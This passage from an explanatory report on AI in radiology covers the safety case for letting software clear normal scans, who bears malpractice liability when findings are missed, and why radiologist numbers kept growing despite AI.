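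Comparing the software's 99.97% with the radiologist in the opening example, who was right about 99.8% of the women cleared, is unfair to the radiologist, who also had to judge the difficult mammograms that the software passes on. If a radiologist read only the 6,000 mammograms the software cleared and found three quarters of the 1.8 cancers among them, 0.45 would be missed, and the radiologist would be right about 99.99% of the women cleared.

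Counting every cancer among the cleared scans against the software is unfair too, because a radiologist would have missed some of them. The fair measure is how many cancers nobody finds only because no radiologist looked:

cancers lost = cancers among the cleared scans × share of those a radiologist would have found

| How the 6,000 scans are chosen | Cancers among them | Negative predictive value | Lost if a radiologist would find 75% | Lost if a radiologist would find 25% |
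|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 48 | 99.2% | 36 | Not realistic |
| Sensitivity of 94%, as in Los Angeles | 4.8 | 99.92% | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Lubarsky's 99.97% | 1.8 | 99.97% | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The true share is probably closer to 25% than to 75%, since a cancer that gets a very low score from good software is often hard for people to see. Nobody can calculate it from the negative predictive value. To measure it, a hospital would have to give the cleared scans to radiologists who do not know the score, and then wait for interval cancers to appear.

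### The arguments over safety

Supporters of autonomous reading argue that it would reduce delays. The British article on normal chest X-rays puts the country's shortfall of radiologists at 30%, with a forecast of 40% by 2028. An estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. Having software report the normal X-rays would shorten the wait for other patients, including those with undetected cancer. The size of the benefit depends on where the software is used. At the Danish hospitals it would have removed only one X-ray in 13 from the queue, and normal X-rays are usually the quickest to read.

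Human readers also miss things. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% in the German programme, even with double reading. Oxipit found a clinically significant error in 1 of every 552 chest X-ray reports by radiologists. This company figure counts only errors that Oxipit's own software noticed, so the real rate could be higher.

The strongest argument against reporting scans without a radiologist is that software can repeat the same error across many patients. A radiologist who begins to miss a kind of tumour affects only their own patients, and a colleague may notice. If Vara's software cleared half of 250,000 mammograms a month, and an update raised the number of cancers among the cleared scans from 3 to 10 per 10,000, about 88 more women a month would wrongly get a normal result. The same program may also give a woman's slow-growing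 tumour a low score at one screening and again at the next, whereas two radiologists tend to miss partly different cancers.

Autonomous reading also removes a radiologist's second look at the scan. Taib's experiment showed that radiologists are a weaker safeguard when they know a scan has a low score. A hospital that already shows scores to its radiologists would therefore lose some protection by removing that second look, but less than it might expect.

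Colleagues usually check radiologists' reports by rereading a sample, and this check is also lost when no radiologist reports the scans. The British article suggests having radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that AI has cleared. This would work fairly well for chest X-rays if wrong reports are as common as in Denmark, but it would be slow for mammograms. At 3 cancers per 10,000 cleared scans, radiologists would have to read more than 3,300 scans on average to come across one cancer, and they would miss some of the cancers.

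Rare diseases are a harder problem on a chest X-ray than on a mammogram, because screening mammography looks for one disease, whereas a normal chest X-ray report implies the absence of hundreds. A disease visible on 1 X-ray in 20,000 would probably not appear at all in a test on 10,000, so a sensitivity of 99.8% in that test would not show whether the software can detect it. ChestLink should leave unfamiliar images to a radiologist, but this works only if an unfamiliar disease makes the software less confident, and networks can be confident about diseases that were not in their training data. Some patients may also need further tests after a normal X-ray, such as a CT scan for a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss.

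Radiologists who saw only abnormal or doubtful X-rays would have more tiring days and might lose their sense of what normal looks like. Trainees also need to see normal scans to develop that sense. Mixing some cleared scans back into the worklists would help with these problems and with auditing, but it would use up part of the time saved.

The case for letting AI clear scans without a radiologist is stronger for screening mammograms than for hospital chest X-rays, because mammograms are checked for one disease and cancers diagnosed later reveal the misses. Interval cancer results from a trial in which radiologists left the cleared scans unread would strengthen it further. Until such results exist, clearing the lowest-risk third of mammograms is easier to defend than clearing 60%.

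### The position in the United States

As of December 2026, no program appears to have FDA authorisation to report X-rays, CT, MRI or mammograms without a radiologist. In all four of the agency's categories of software that interprets radiology images, a doctor is expected to read the scan. But the FDA does not rule out autonomous diagnosis. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease in primary care, with no clinician interpreting the result. A maker of radiology software could apply by the same De Novo route, but would need evidence that the software is safe to use without a radiologist.

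Oxipit told The Verge in 2022 that it planned to apply to the FDA, according to a post on Slashdot. Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, reports that the American College of Radiology and the RSNA asked the FDA not to develop a route yet for autonomous AI, which they defined to include programs that identify normal examinations. Their main reason was that there was no reliable way to show that a program works across different hospitals.

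Recent FDA decisions have moved towards software that drafts reports. In November 2026 Harrison.ai announced that its report-drafting software had a breakthrough designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). Aidoc's report-drafting software had held one since June. Neither designation permits sale.

State rules are another barrier, and Katz wants New York to change its own. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that readings by AI alone would immediately harm and kill patients. The Spanish trial does not support so strong a prediction, at least for low-risk mammograms, but it does not settle the matter for American clinics. American radiologists recall several times as many women as European ones, so letting AI clear scans would probably spare more women a false alarm in the United States. An American programme would first have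 to show that it misses no more cancers than the single radiologist who reads each scan now.

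## 2023 to 2026: Who answers for a missed finding

Regulators decide whether a hospital may use a program, but a patient whose radiologist missed a cancer or a brain haemorrhage has to seek compensation through the courts. In the United States, the radiologist is usually held responsible for the miss, whether or not software was used. Radiologists were often sued long before AI. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports on an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases over 30 years, in which 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. The average payment in radiology was $344,197 between 2010 and 2025, up from about $184,000 in the two decades before.

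### What a patient has to prove

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that a patient suing for malpractice must show that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. The duty is seldom disputed, because a radiologist who reads a scan owes care to the patient even if they never meet.

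A breach means falling below the standard of care, which *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* defines as the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances. Competent radiologists miss findings, so a missed finding is not automatically a breach. In the Danish screening study by Elhakim and colleagues, even pairs of radiologists missed about a quarter of the cancers.

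Jurors find this distinction hard to apply. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once lay jurors can see an abnormality themselves, it is difficult to persuade them to excuse a specialist who missed it. A saved AI mark makes the defence harder still because it dates from the day of the reading, so the radiologist cannot say that the abnormality became obvious only in hindsight.

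The patient also has to prove that the mistake caused harm. If a radiologist overlooked a lung cancer that had already spread too far to treat, an earlier report might have changed nothing, and the claim could fail even though the reading was careless.

### The radiologist, the hospital and the manufacturer

American law holds physicians responsible for malpractice whether or not they used AI, and no federal statute divides liability between them and the software's maker, according to *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) in the managed care journal AJMC. Radiologists therefore cannot defend a report by saying that the program wrote it.

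A hospital can be liable for the negligence of its employees under a rule called vicarious liability, which *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* suggests courts might extend to software working as a kind of subordinate. The rule may not apply to the many American radiologists who belong to separate practices. A hospital can also be liable for its own negligence, for example if it installs a program without testing it or ignores evidence that the program has become less accurate.

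The manufacturer is harder to hold liable. Product liability requires a defect, and a program that misses 10% of lung clots may be working as its label describes. Manufacturers can also rely on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a maker that properly informs the doctor about a product's limits has done its duty to the patient. Christoph Wald of the Mayo Clinic and colleagues argue that programs that draft whole reports strain this doctrine, because the radiologist cannot see what such a model learned from its training data and may be unable to verify its output in the time available (reported in Hall, 2026, *Seven Key Questions on AI, Liability and the Shifting Standard of Care*). The objection is fair for measurements and risk scores, which a radiologist can't check by eye, but weaker for a statement such as "no pneumothorax", which the radiologist can check against the image.

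A manufacturer's liability also depends on how its device reached the market. In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), the US Supreme Court let patients bring state claims over a device with 510(k) clearance. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), it blocked most such claims over devices with premarket approval. Most radiology AI has 510(k) clearance, so its makers generally lack the protection Riegel gives. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall University, told AJMC that they still have little exposure in practice and that individual practitioners are left "holding the bag".

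### The AI flags a finding and the radiologist dismisses it

Suppose software marks a possible brain haemorrhage on a CT scan, the radiologist decides it is a false alarm, and the patient turns out to have been bleeding. The patient's lawyer can show the jury the mark. The radiologist can reply that the software raises many false alarms and that dismissing them is part of the job.

Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues tested how jurors would react in an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025. They gave 1,334 American adults a description of a lawsuit against a radiologist. For 652 of them the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and for the other 682 a lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, which differed only in what they said about AI, and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of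 care. A "no" counted as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results:

| What participants learned about AI | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
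| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had found the abnormality missed by the radiologist, the share of participants who blamed the radiologist was about 17 percentage points higher for the brain bleed and about 14 points higher for the cancer than when no AI was involved. Each version had only about 130 to 140 participants, so differences of less than about 11 points could easily be due to chance, but both of these increases were larger than that.

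Disclosing the false alarm rate removed the penalty in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case it lowered blame by less than 6 points, within the margin of error. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* quotes Bernstein saying that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect". The brain bleed results fit that explanation, but the cancer results give little sign that one statistic is enough to correct the belief. The researchers suggest that participants may have judged the two diseases and outcomes differently.

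Lawyers on both sides will want to quote such error rates, and jurors could easily misunderstand them, because they depend on how common bleeds are. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 head scans show a bleed. If a good program finds 27 of them and raises 27 false alarms, half of its flags are wrong. If a worse program finds only 21 and raises the same number of false alarms, only about 1% of its clear results are wrong. A radiologist accused of missing the same bleed as the worse program could truthfully tell the jury the 1% figure, but it would be little evidence of how hard the bleed was to see.

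### Reading before and after the AI

In a second experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, the same group tested whether the radiologist's working method affected the blame. All 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with stroke symptoms. The AI flagged the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

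In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it without AI and then again with the AI's result, and reached the same conclusion both times. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient after the single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double reading. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 11 to 33 percentage points, so participants were clearly less likely to side with the patient after the double reading, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

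The double reading reduced blame to about the level in the first experiment's version with no AI, although the participants were different. The radiologist overruled the AI, so deference to the machine can't be the reason for the blame here, although AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see a single reading as deference. Participants may have thought that someone who looked twice had taken more care. The experiment doesn't show whether blame fell because there were two readings or because one came before the AI's result.

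Bernstein told AJMC in *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that practices must weigh the lower legal risk of double reading against the extra reading time. Double reading may also impress jurors without helping patients. Agarwal's experiment with radiologists found no effect of reading order on diagnostic quality, so a hospital that adopted double reading might lose fewer lawsuits but miss just as many bleeds.

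### Both the AI and the radiologist miss it

A radiologist who reports a scan as normal is responsible for that reading, even if the software also left the scan unmarked. The AI's miss is at most evidence that the abnormality was hard to see. In the first experiment, the miss alone made no significant difference, but it helped the defence in the brain bleed case when participants also learned that only 1% of the AI's normal results were wrong.

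The patient might also sue the manufacturer, and would then have to show that the software was defective and that its failure to mark the finding affected the report. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out that the opacity of these systems makes this difficult. The best witness would be the radiologist. Testifying that the unmarked scan was reassuring would support the patient's case, but it would also come close to admitting a less careful search than the standard of care requires. Experiments on automation bias show that such reassurance is common even among experienced readers, so the patient could argue that the manufacturer should have foreseen it and warned radiologists. The manufacturer would have a strong defense if its instructions told radiologists to read every scan in full.

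False alarms can also lead to lawsuits. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?* describes a patient who takes blood thinners for a lung clot that software wrongly reported, and who then bleeds. The radiologist would have to explain why they accepted the software's finding.

### The hospital owns a tool and does not use it

A hospital might buy software for detecting lung clots, run it only on emergency scans, and then miss a clot on a cancer patient's routine scan. Because the software never analyzed that scan, the patient could not blame a software error or a radiologist who overruled it. The patient would have to argue that the hospital was negligent in not running the software.

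*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging view that as tools become accurate and common, a doctor who doesn't use them could be negligent. Most tools have probably not reached that point, because the standard of care depends largely on what competent colleagues do, and Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that only 48% of radiologists used AI. Courts occasionally require more than the profession's usual practice. In Helling v. Carey (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held eye doctors liable for not giving a simple pressure test to a patient under 40, although their specialty did not routinely test people that young. Few courts have followed that decision.

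The patient in this example has an unusual advantage in proving causation, because the hospital can still run the software on the scan. If the software flagged the missed finding, that would be good evidence that it could have helped, but would not prove that the radiologist would have accepted the flag. The patient would also need evidence that using the tool improves care. That evidence is much stronger for breast screening than for triage of brain haemorrhage, where the Alabama study found no gain in speed or accuracy. A hospital that tested the software, found too many false alarms and recorded its reasons for switching it off would be in a better position than one that forgot about it.

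Using a tool beyond its clearance carries the opposite risk. Wald and colleagues recommend that hospitals withhold results from such use until they have validated them, or label them "non-diagnostic" when sending them to other doctors.

### What mock jurors can and cannot show

Random assignment makes the comparisons between versions credible, but the absolute percentages deserve much less weight. Participants decided alone, online, from a short description, whereas real jurors see the scan, hear experts for each side and have to agree with one another. An expert might persuade jurors that the bleed was subtle, or that any first-year trainee would have seen it, and either argument could easily outweigh the effect of an AI result. Participants also considered only whether the radiologist had breached the duty of care, but a real patient would still need to prove that the breach caused harm.

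Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most malpractice claims settle out of court, and lawyers set settlement amounts partly by predicting what a jury would do. Even a rough prediction of jurors' reactions could therefore affect what hospitals pay.

Relying on experts instead of jurors may not avoid the problem in other legal systems. In German malpractice cases, courts usually appoint a medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case. Tacconelli and colleagues asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice on the dose of a cancer drug. When the advice matched standard care, the German physicians rated accepting it at 6.03 and rejecting it at 5.31 on a reasonableness scale from 1 to 7. The Americans gave 5.45 and 4.74. When the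 AI recommended a non-standard dose, neither group clearly preferred accepting or rejecting it. The experiment involved no scans, and its physicians came from only four academic hospitals. The results suggest that people judge doctors more harshly for rejecting an AI's advice mainly when the advice matches standard care, as when an AI correctly marks a bleed.

These results give radiologists a reason to accept AI flags they believe are wrong. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both mock-juror studies, says in the Penn State account, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Radiologists who accept a false flag are rarely sued, but the patient still undergoes the extra tests.

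The size of this incentive can be estimated roughly. Suppose a radiologist thinks only about legal risk and dismisses a flag when

chance that the finding is real × chance of losing in court × cost of losing < the radiologist's own cost of following it up

In the brain bleed case, the AI's flag raised the share of participants siding with the patient from 56.3% to 72.9%, a factor of 1.3. A radiologist who would otherwise dismiss findings with less than a 2% chance of being real would lower that limit modestly, to about 1.5%. A recorded flag may have a larger effect by encouraging patients to sue, but neither experiment measured this.

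Deferring to the AI can also harm patients. In the stroke scenario, a radiologist who accepted a false flag from the AI would keep the patient from receiving a drug that might have limited the brain damage. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports Bernstein's concern that doctors will order more follow-up scans to protect themselves.

*Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images. Wald and colleagues think it may be prudent to preserve the outputs, the software version and the audit logs. The logs would show a jury the flag the radiologist dismissed, but they could also show the hundreds of flags the same radiologist had rightly dismissed that year.

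### Insurance and indemnities

Malpractice insurers have been reluctant to cover software that reports scans on its own, because they fear a single fault could harm many patients at once. In the earlier example, a faulty update wrongly cleared 88 more women a month. If one in ten of them won the average recent American malpractice payment, the fault would cost about $3 million for every month it went unnoticed.

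Mousa reports that standard contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed and signed, and that the insurer Berkley has a clause called the "Absolute AI Exclusion". Mousa doesn't say how many policies have such terms, so the number of hospitals affected is unclear. A contract that covers only reviewed and signed readings would leave a hospital uninsured for the reports that the European certificates for autonomous reading allow. Coverage would also be uncertain if a radiologist signed a draft report without looking at the scan, since a signature alone may not count as a review.

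Manufacturers can promise to pay for their software's errors. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the IDx-DR eye test, carries product liability insurance and indemnifies clinics for damages caused by the software's misclassifications. To be covered, a clinic has to follow the FDA label exactly, which requires an adult patient with no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy and good-quality photographs. A patient can still sue the clinic, and the indemnity is worth only as much as the company can pay, but it gives the company a financial reason to make the software reject poor images.

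Wald and colleagues expect liability to shift towards manufacturers if autonomous systems spread. Manufacturers would find it harder to indemnify a chest X-ray program than an eye test, because reporting an X-ray as normal covers hundreds of diseases and they would be promising to pay for missing any of them.

### Court cases and proposed reforms

No published court ruling appears to have decided who is liable for a finding missed by a radiologist using AI. The lack of rulings is only weak evidence that such disputes are rare, since settlements are usually confidential and trials take years. Berlin found that the first lawsuits over new kinds of imaging came more than ten years after the introduction of ultrasound, eight years after CT and four years after MRI. Lawsuits over missed findings also tend to involve several parties. Stempniak's *Patient sues teleradiology firm, claiming CT misread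 delayed critical stroke care* describes a 2026 complaint in Georgia whose defendants include a hospital system, a remote reading company and a telemedicine company.

The closest precedent is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), a heart-screening case decided by the Supreme Court of Alabama. Joshua Sampson had tests at an Alabama clinic that used the HeartWise system, and later died. His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic's operator and two doctors. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial, but the Supreme Court of Alabama reversed part of that decision and sent the case back. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the software's developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Radiology software usually comes with similar terms, so the case favours manufacturers, but it binds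 only Alabama's courts and did not involve a program that interprets scans.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest organisation of US doctors, called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI injures a patient despite proper use. It wants manufacturers to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations, and hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a product to be held responsible for the harm it causes. The last proposal is the most persuasive, since a radiologist who cannot refuse a tool has little control over its errors. Protecting physicians from liability could strengthen their incentive to defer to AI. If the law protected radiologists who followed a wrong AI result but not those who wrongly overruled a correct one, accepting every flag would be their safest legal course.

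### The European directive

European law will soon make it easier to sue manufacturers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product, which settles a long dispute. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while software sold earlier stays under the 1985 rules. Under both versions, a patient must prove that a defect in the product caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

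The Directive also eases the burden of proof. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may have to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects that arise from updates under their control, and cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured patient. A licence like the one in the Alabama case would therefore give a manufacturer less protection in Europe.

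A missed cancer alone would still not prove a defect. The test is whether the product provided the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect a program to find every cancer. A patient would have a stronger case if an update had lowered the program's sensitivity, or if the maker had claimed accuracy on a type of scanner where the program performed badly. Monitoring data that hospitals and makers collect after sale could supply evidence of either problem.

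The Directive covers only products, so radiologists remain under national malpractice law. In Romania, for example, *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* explains that a patient must show harm, fault and a causal link between the radiologist's conduct and the harm. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for AI's errors and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. The Directive allows some sharing, because a patient can claim against the manufacturer under its rules and against the radiologist under national law.

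## 2016 to 2026: Why the number of radiologists grew, and how the forecasts changed

Liability and insurance gave American hospitals reasons to keep having radiologists sign every report, but these reasons do not explain why hospitals kept hiring more radiologists, at higher pay, in a decade when the software improved so much.

### The American figures

A Yale team led by Ajay Malhotra counted practising radiologists and training posts, as AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports. Imaging Technology News (2024) gives a separate count of radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients. The pay figures come from surveys by the medical news site Medscape, and the caseload figure comes from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*.

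| United States | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists | 34,328 in 2010 | 38,306 in 2022 | +12% |
| Radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.1 in 2010 | 11.5 in 2022 | +4% |
| Radiologists enrolled in Medicare | 30,723 in 2014 | 36,024 in 2023 | +17% |
| Diagnostic training posts | 1,129 in 2022 | 1,239 in 2026 | +10% |
| Average pay | $526,000 (2025 survey) | $571,000 (2026 survey) | +9% |
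| Caseload | 2018 | Early 2025 | +25% |

The number of radiologists is a poor test of Hinton's forecast. Training takes six or seven years, so most of the doctors who joined the workforce by 2022 had chosen radiology before he made it or soon afterwards. Training posts, pay and vacancies respond faster.

Programmes offered 1,208 diagnostic posts in 2025, a record at the time, and 1,239 in 2026. Mousa describes the 1,208 as covering all radiology specialties, but the breakdown in AuntMinnie shows that it excludes interventional radiology, in which doctors treat patients through small incisions while watching live images. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) includes those posts and counts 1,478, up 5% in a year.

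The number of applicants for diagnostic radiology training fell by 15.5% between 2023 and 2026, according to APDR, the association of American radiology programme directors. APDR still expected about 2,000 applicants for fewer than 1,300 posts, and only 25 of the 1,239 posts went unfilled. Tonie Reincke, an interventional radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that talk of AI replacing radiologists may put students off and worsen the shortage. The fall in applications is consistent with her concern, but other specialties may instead have become more attractive.

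If programmes had stopped admitting doctors for five years from 2016, the country would have lost five classes of at least about 1,000 each. That is more than 5,000 radiologists, about one in seven of the present workforce.

Mousa gives radiologists' average pay in 2025 as $520,000, second among the specialties. Those figures come from the first version of the Medscape survey, which Medscape later corrected to $526,000 and third place, according to Radiology Business' *Medscape drops radiology to 3rd highest paid specialty*. AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth* reports that in the next survey pay rose about 3% for all doctors, compared with 9% for radiologists. A survey by the doctors' network Doximity found a smaller rise for radiologists of 6.6%, according to AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*.

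Vacancies are harder to measure. The recruiting platform RadBoard found 7,469 active job postings for radiologists in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. There was nearly one posting for every five practising radiologists, but a hospital and a recruiter may advertise the same job, so some postings may be duplicates. AuntMinnie's *ASRT survey shows vacancy rates still high among imaging departments* gives vacancy rates for technologists, not radiologists. In CT, 19.4% of technologist jobs were vacant in 2025, the highest share on record. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, estimates that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than a labour market of its size should have. If hospitals filled these jobs, radiologists would presumably have more scans to read.

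The Mayo Clinic is an often-cited example. Its radiology staff in Rochester, Minnesota, had grown by 55% since 2016, to 400, while the clinic came to use more than 250 AI models in radiology and cardiology, according to Stempniak's *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. This shows that a hospital can adopt a lot of AI and still hire, but Mayo's growth was several times the national rate. The number of American practices with radiologists fell by 14.7% between 2014 and 2023 as large groups absorbed small ones, so losses elsewhere offset some of the growth at big institutions.

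### Britain

Britain has a similar shortage under a very different payment system. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, to which every National Health Service (NHS) radiology department replied, counts the equivalent of 4,513 full-time radiologists in permanent posts. The number of consultants, the senior specialists, grew by 4.3% in a year, while the number of complex scans in England, such as CT and MRI, grew by 9%. Over five years, consultant numbers grew by an average of 3.9% a year and complex scans by 5.9%, which works out at about 10% more complex scans per consultant.

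The College, which campaigns for more radiologists, estimates that the country has 2,313 fewer consultants than it needs for safe and effective care, a shortfall of 32%. The figure is not a count of advertised jobs, and 38% of departments had a hiring freeze in 2025, twice the share of the year before. Spending is firmer evidence of demand. In 2025 hospitals paid £362 million for outside companies, overtime and temporary staff to report scans, enough to employ about 3,000 consultants. Young doctors do not seem to have been put off, as there were about 11 applicants for each first-year training post in 2025, up from 4 in 2013.

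### Mousa's explanations

Mousa argues that software has not replaced radiologists because programs do worse in hospitals than in tests, the law and insurers make it hard for machines to read images alone, and reading images is less than half of a radiologist's work.

The evidence for the first explanation is good, at least for the programs of 2017 to 2022. Mousa adds that programs for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60% of the models on sale but cover a minority of American scans. A hospital could therefore own software that worked perfectly and still need radiologists for most of its work. This explanation has weakened. In MASAI, AI cut readings by 44% in an ordinary Swedish screening programme, and vision-language models can attempt a report on any scan, though the reports aren't yet reliable.

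According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and some malpractice policies exclude reports that no doctor has signed. Mousa also says that a retrained model needs new approval, but this is not always true, because companies can agree planned changes with the FDA in advance. Such rules prevent AI from reading scans alone. It could still save radiologists time under these rules, but so far it has saved little.

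The British figures are useful because NHS departments do not depend on American insurance. Three quarters of them use AI. Among departments that use it to help interpret images, 13% of clinical directors, the radiologists who run the departments, say it has reduced the workload and 15% say it has increased it. Only 11% of departments use AI to draft reports, and 24% of their directors say the workload has fallen as a result. These are impressions rather than measurements, and some departments had only just installed their software. Still, if legal limits were the main obstacle, more departments would probably report large savings from the uses that the law already allows. The limits will matter more as the software improves.

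### How much of the day goes on reading

The third explanation depends on Mousa's statement that radiologists spend 36% of their time interpreting images. According to Health Imaging, Deljit Dhanoa and colleagues at the University of British Columbia got this figure (36.4% before rounding) by observing radiologists at one academic and two community hospitals around Vancouver over 20 working days in October and November 2012. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* reports that they observed 14 radiologists, all hospital staff.

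One reader of Mousa's article fairly objected that many radiologists now read scans entirely from home, with almost no patient contact and little contact with other doctors. In Britain about 10% of licensed consultants do most of their work for remote reading companies, and the College estimates that three in ten NHS consultants do some part-time work for them. In the United States, an analysis of job listings from early 2026, reported by AuntMinnie, found remote work in only 12.8% of hospital systems' listings, but that figure excludes companies that specialise in remote reading, which do their own hiring.

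Newer figures for the share of time ordinary radiologists spend reading scans are also higher than 36%. British consultants spend an estimated 48% of their time reporting, 31% alone and 17% with a trainee. AuntMinnie's *Rad assistants can save practices hundreds of noninterpretive task hours* cites an estimate that tasks other than reading take up to 44% of the day, which leaves at least 56% for reading.

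Most of the gap between Langlotz's average of two thirds and Mousa's figure is a matter of definition. Langlotz's average combines the Vancouver study behind Mousa's figure with a study of a single trainee in brain imaging. If Vancouver had contributed 36.4% to an average of 66.7%, the trainee would have had to spend 97% of the day reading, which is hardly possible. Langlotz's category, performing and interpreting examinations, evidently includes much more than reading.

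### What happens to the hours

Suppose a department needs 100 hours of radiologists' time for a given number of scans, and radiologists spend 36 of those hours reading. If AI halves the reading time, the department saves 18 hours and needs 82, an 18% fall in hours per scan. If the number of scans then rises by 22%, the department needs 82 × 1.22, or about 100 hours again, so it needs as many radiologists as before.

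The calculation for the 2016 forecasts let machines take over all of the reading. Suppose instead that AI saves only a share *r* of the reading time. With *s* still the share of time spent reading, and *g* the factor by which the number of scans grows (1.22 for a 22% rise):

hours needed afterwards = hours needed before × g × (1 − s × r)

The result depends heavily on *s*. For a remote reader who spends 80% of the day on images, halving the reading time cuts hours per scan by 40%, so the number of scans has to rise by 67% to keep total working hours the same. The last column uses the 15.5% saving in reporting time that Northwestern University measured with draft X-ray reports, as if it applied to every kind of scan.

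| Share of time spent reading | Hours per scan if AI halves reading time | Rise in scans that restores the hours | Rise needed if AI saves 15.5% of reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% (Vancouver, 2012) | −18% | 22% | 6% |
| 48% (Britain, 2025) | −24% | 32% | 8% |
| 56% (Australian estimate) | −28% | 39% | 10% |
| 80% (a remote reader, assumed) | −40% | 67% | 14% |

American caseloads rose by 25% in about seven years. This growth would offset a halving of reading time if reading is 36% of the job, but if it is 80%, the country would need a quarter fewer hours than before, since 1.25 × 0.60 = 0.75. With savings as large as Northwestern measured, the growth in scans outweighs the time saved in every row, which is probably the simplest reason why AI has not reduced the number of radiologists. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that its software saves radiologists close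 to an hour per shift. In a nine-hour shift, 13% more scans would use up that hour.

The calculation assumes that the rest of the job grows in step with the number of scans. Some of it does, such as calls to other doctors about what a scan shows, but teaching and administration may not. If none of the other work grew, only more reading could replace the 18 hours lost from the 36-hour share, so scans would have to double, whatever share of the job was reading. A radiologist's other duties reduce the initial effect of automation, but they help to restore the lost hours only if they grow with the number of scans. At least one of these duties has been growing fast. British consultants' time on multidisciplinary meetings, where specialists discuss patients together, rose by 60% in the decade to 2025, from about 4 hours a week to 6.4.

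### The move from film to digital images

Mousa attributes the continuing increase in scans to elastic demand, meaning that when the price of something falls, people buy so much more of it that total spending on it rises. The price of a scan includes the wait for the result as well as the money.

Radiology already went through one large saving of labour in the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Mousa also reports that the median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients sent home from emergency departments, and from 84 to 35 for those admitted. No radiologists lost their jobs. The number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

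That rise was more than enough to offset a 27% gain in productivity, but offsetting a 98% gain would have required nearly twice as many scans. CT use probably grew faster than imaging as a whole, and the population also grew, so the extra scans may have offset the time saved on each one. The comparison is also rough because it compares one Canadian hospital with the whole United States. Scanners became much faster in the same years, which would have increased the number of scans even if hospitals had kept film.

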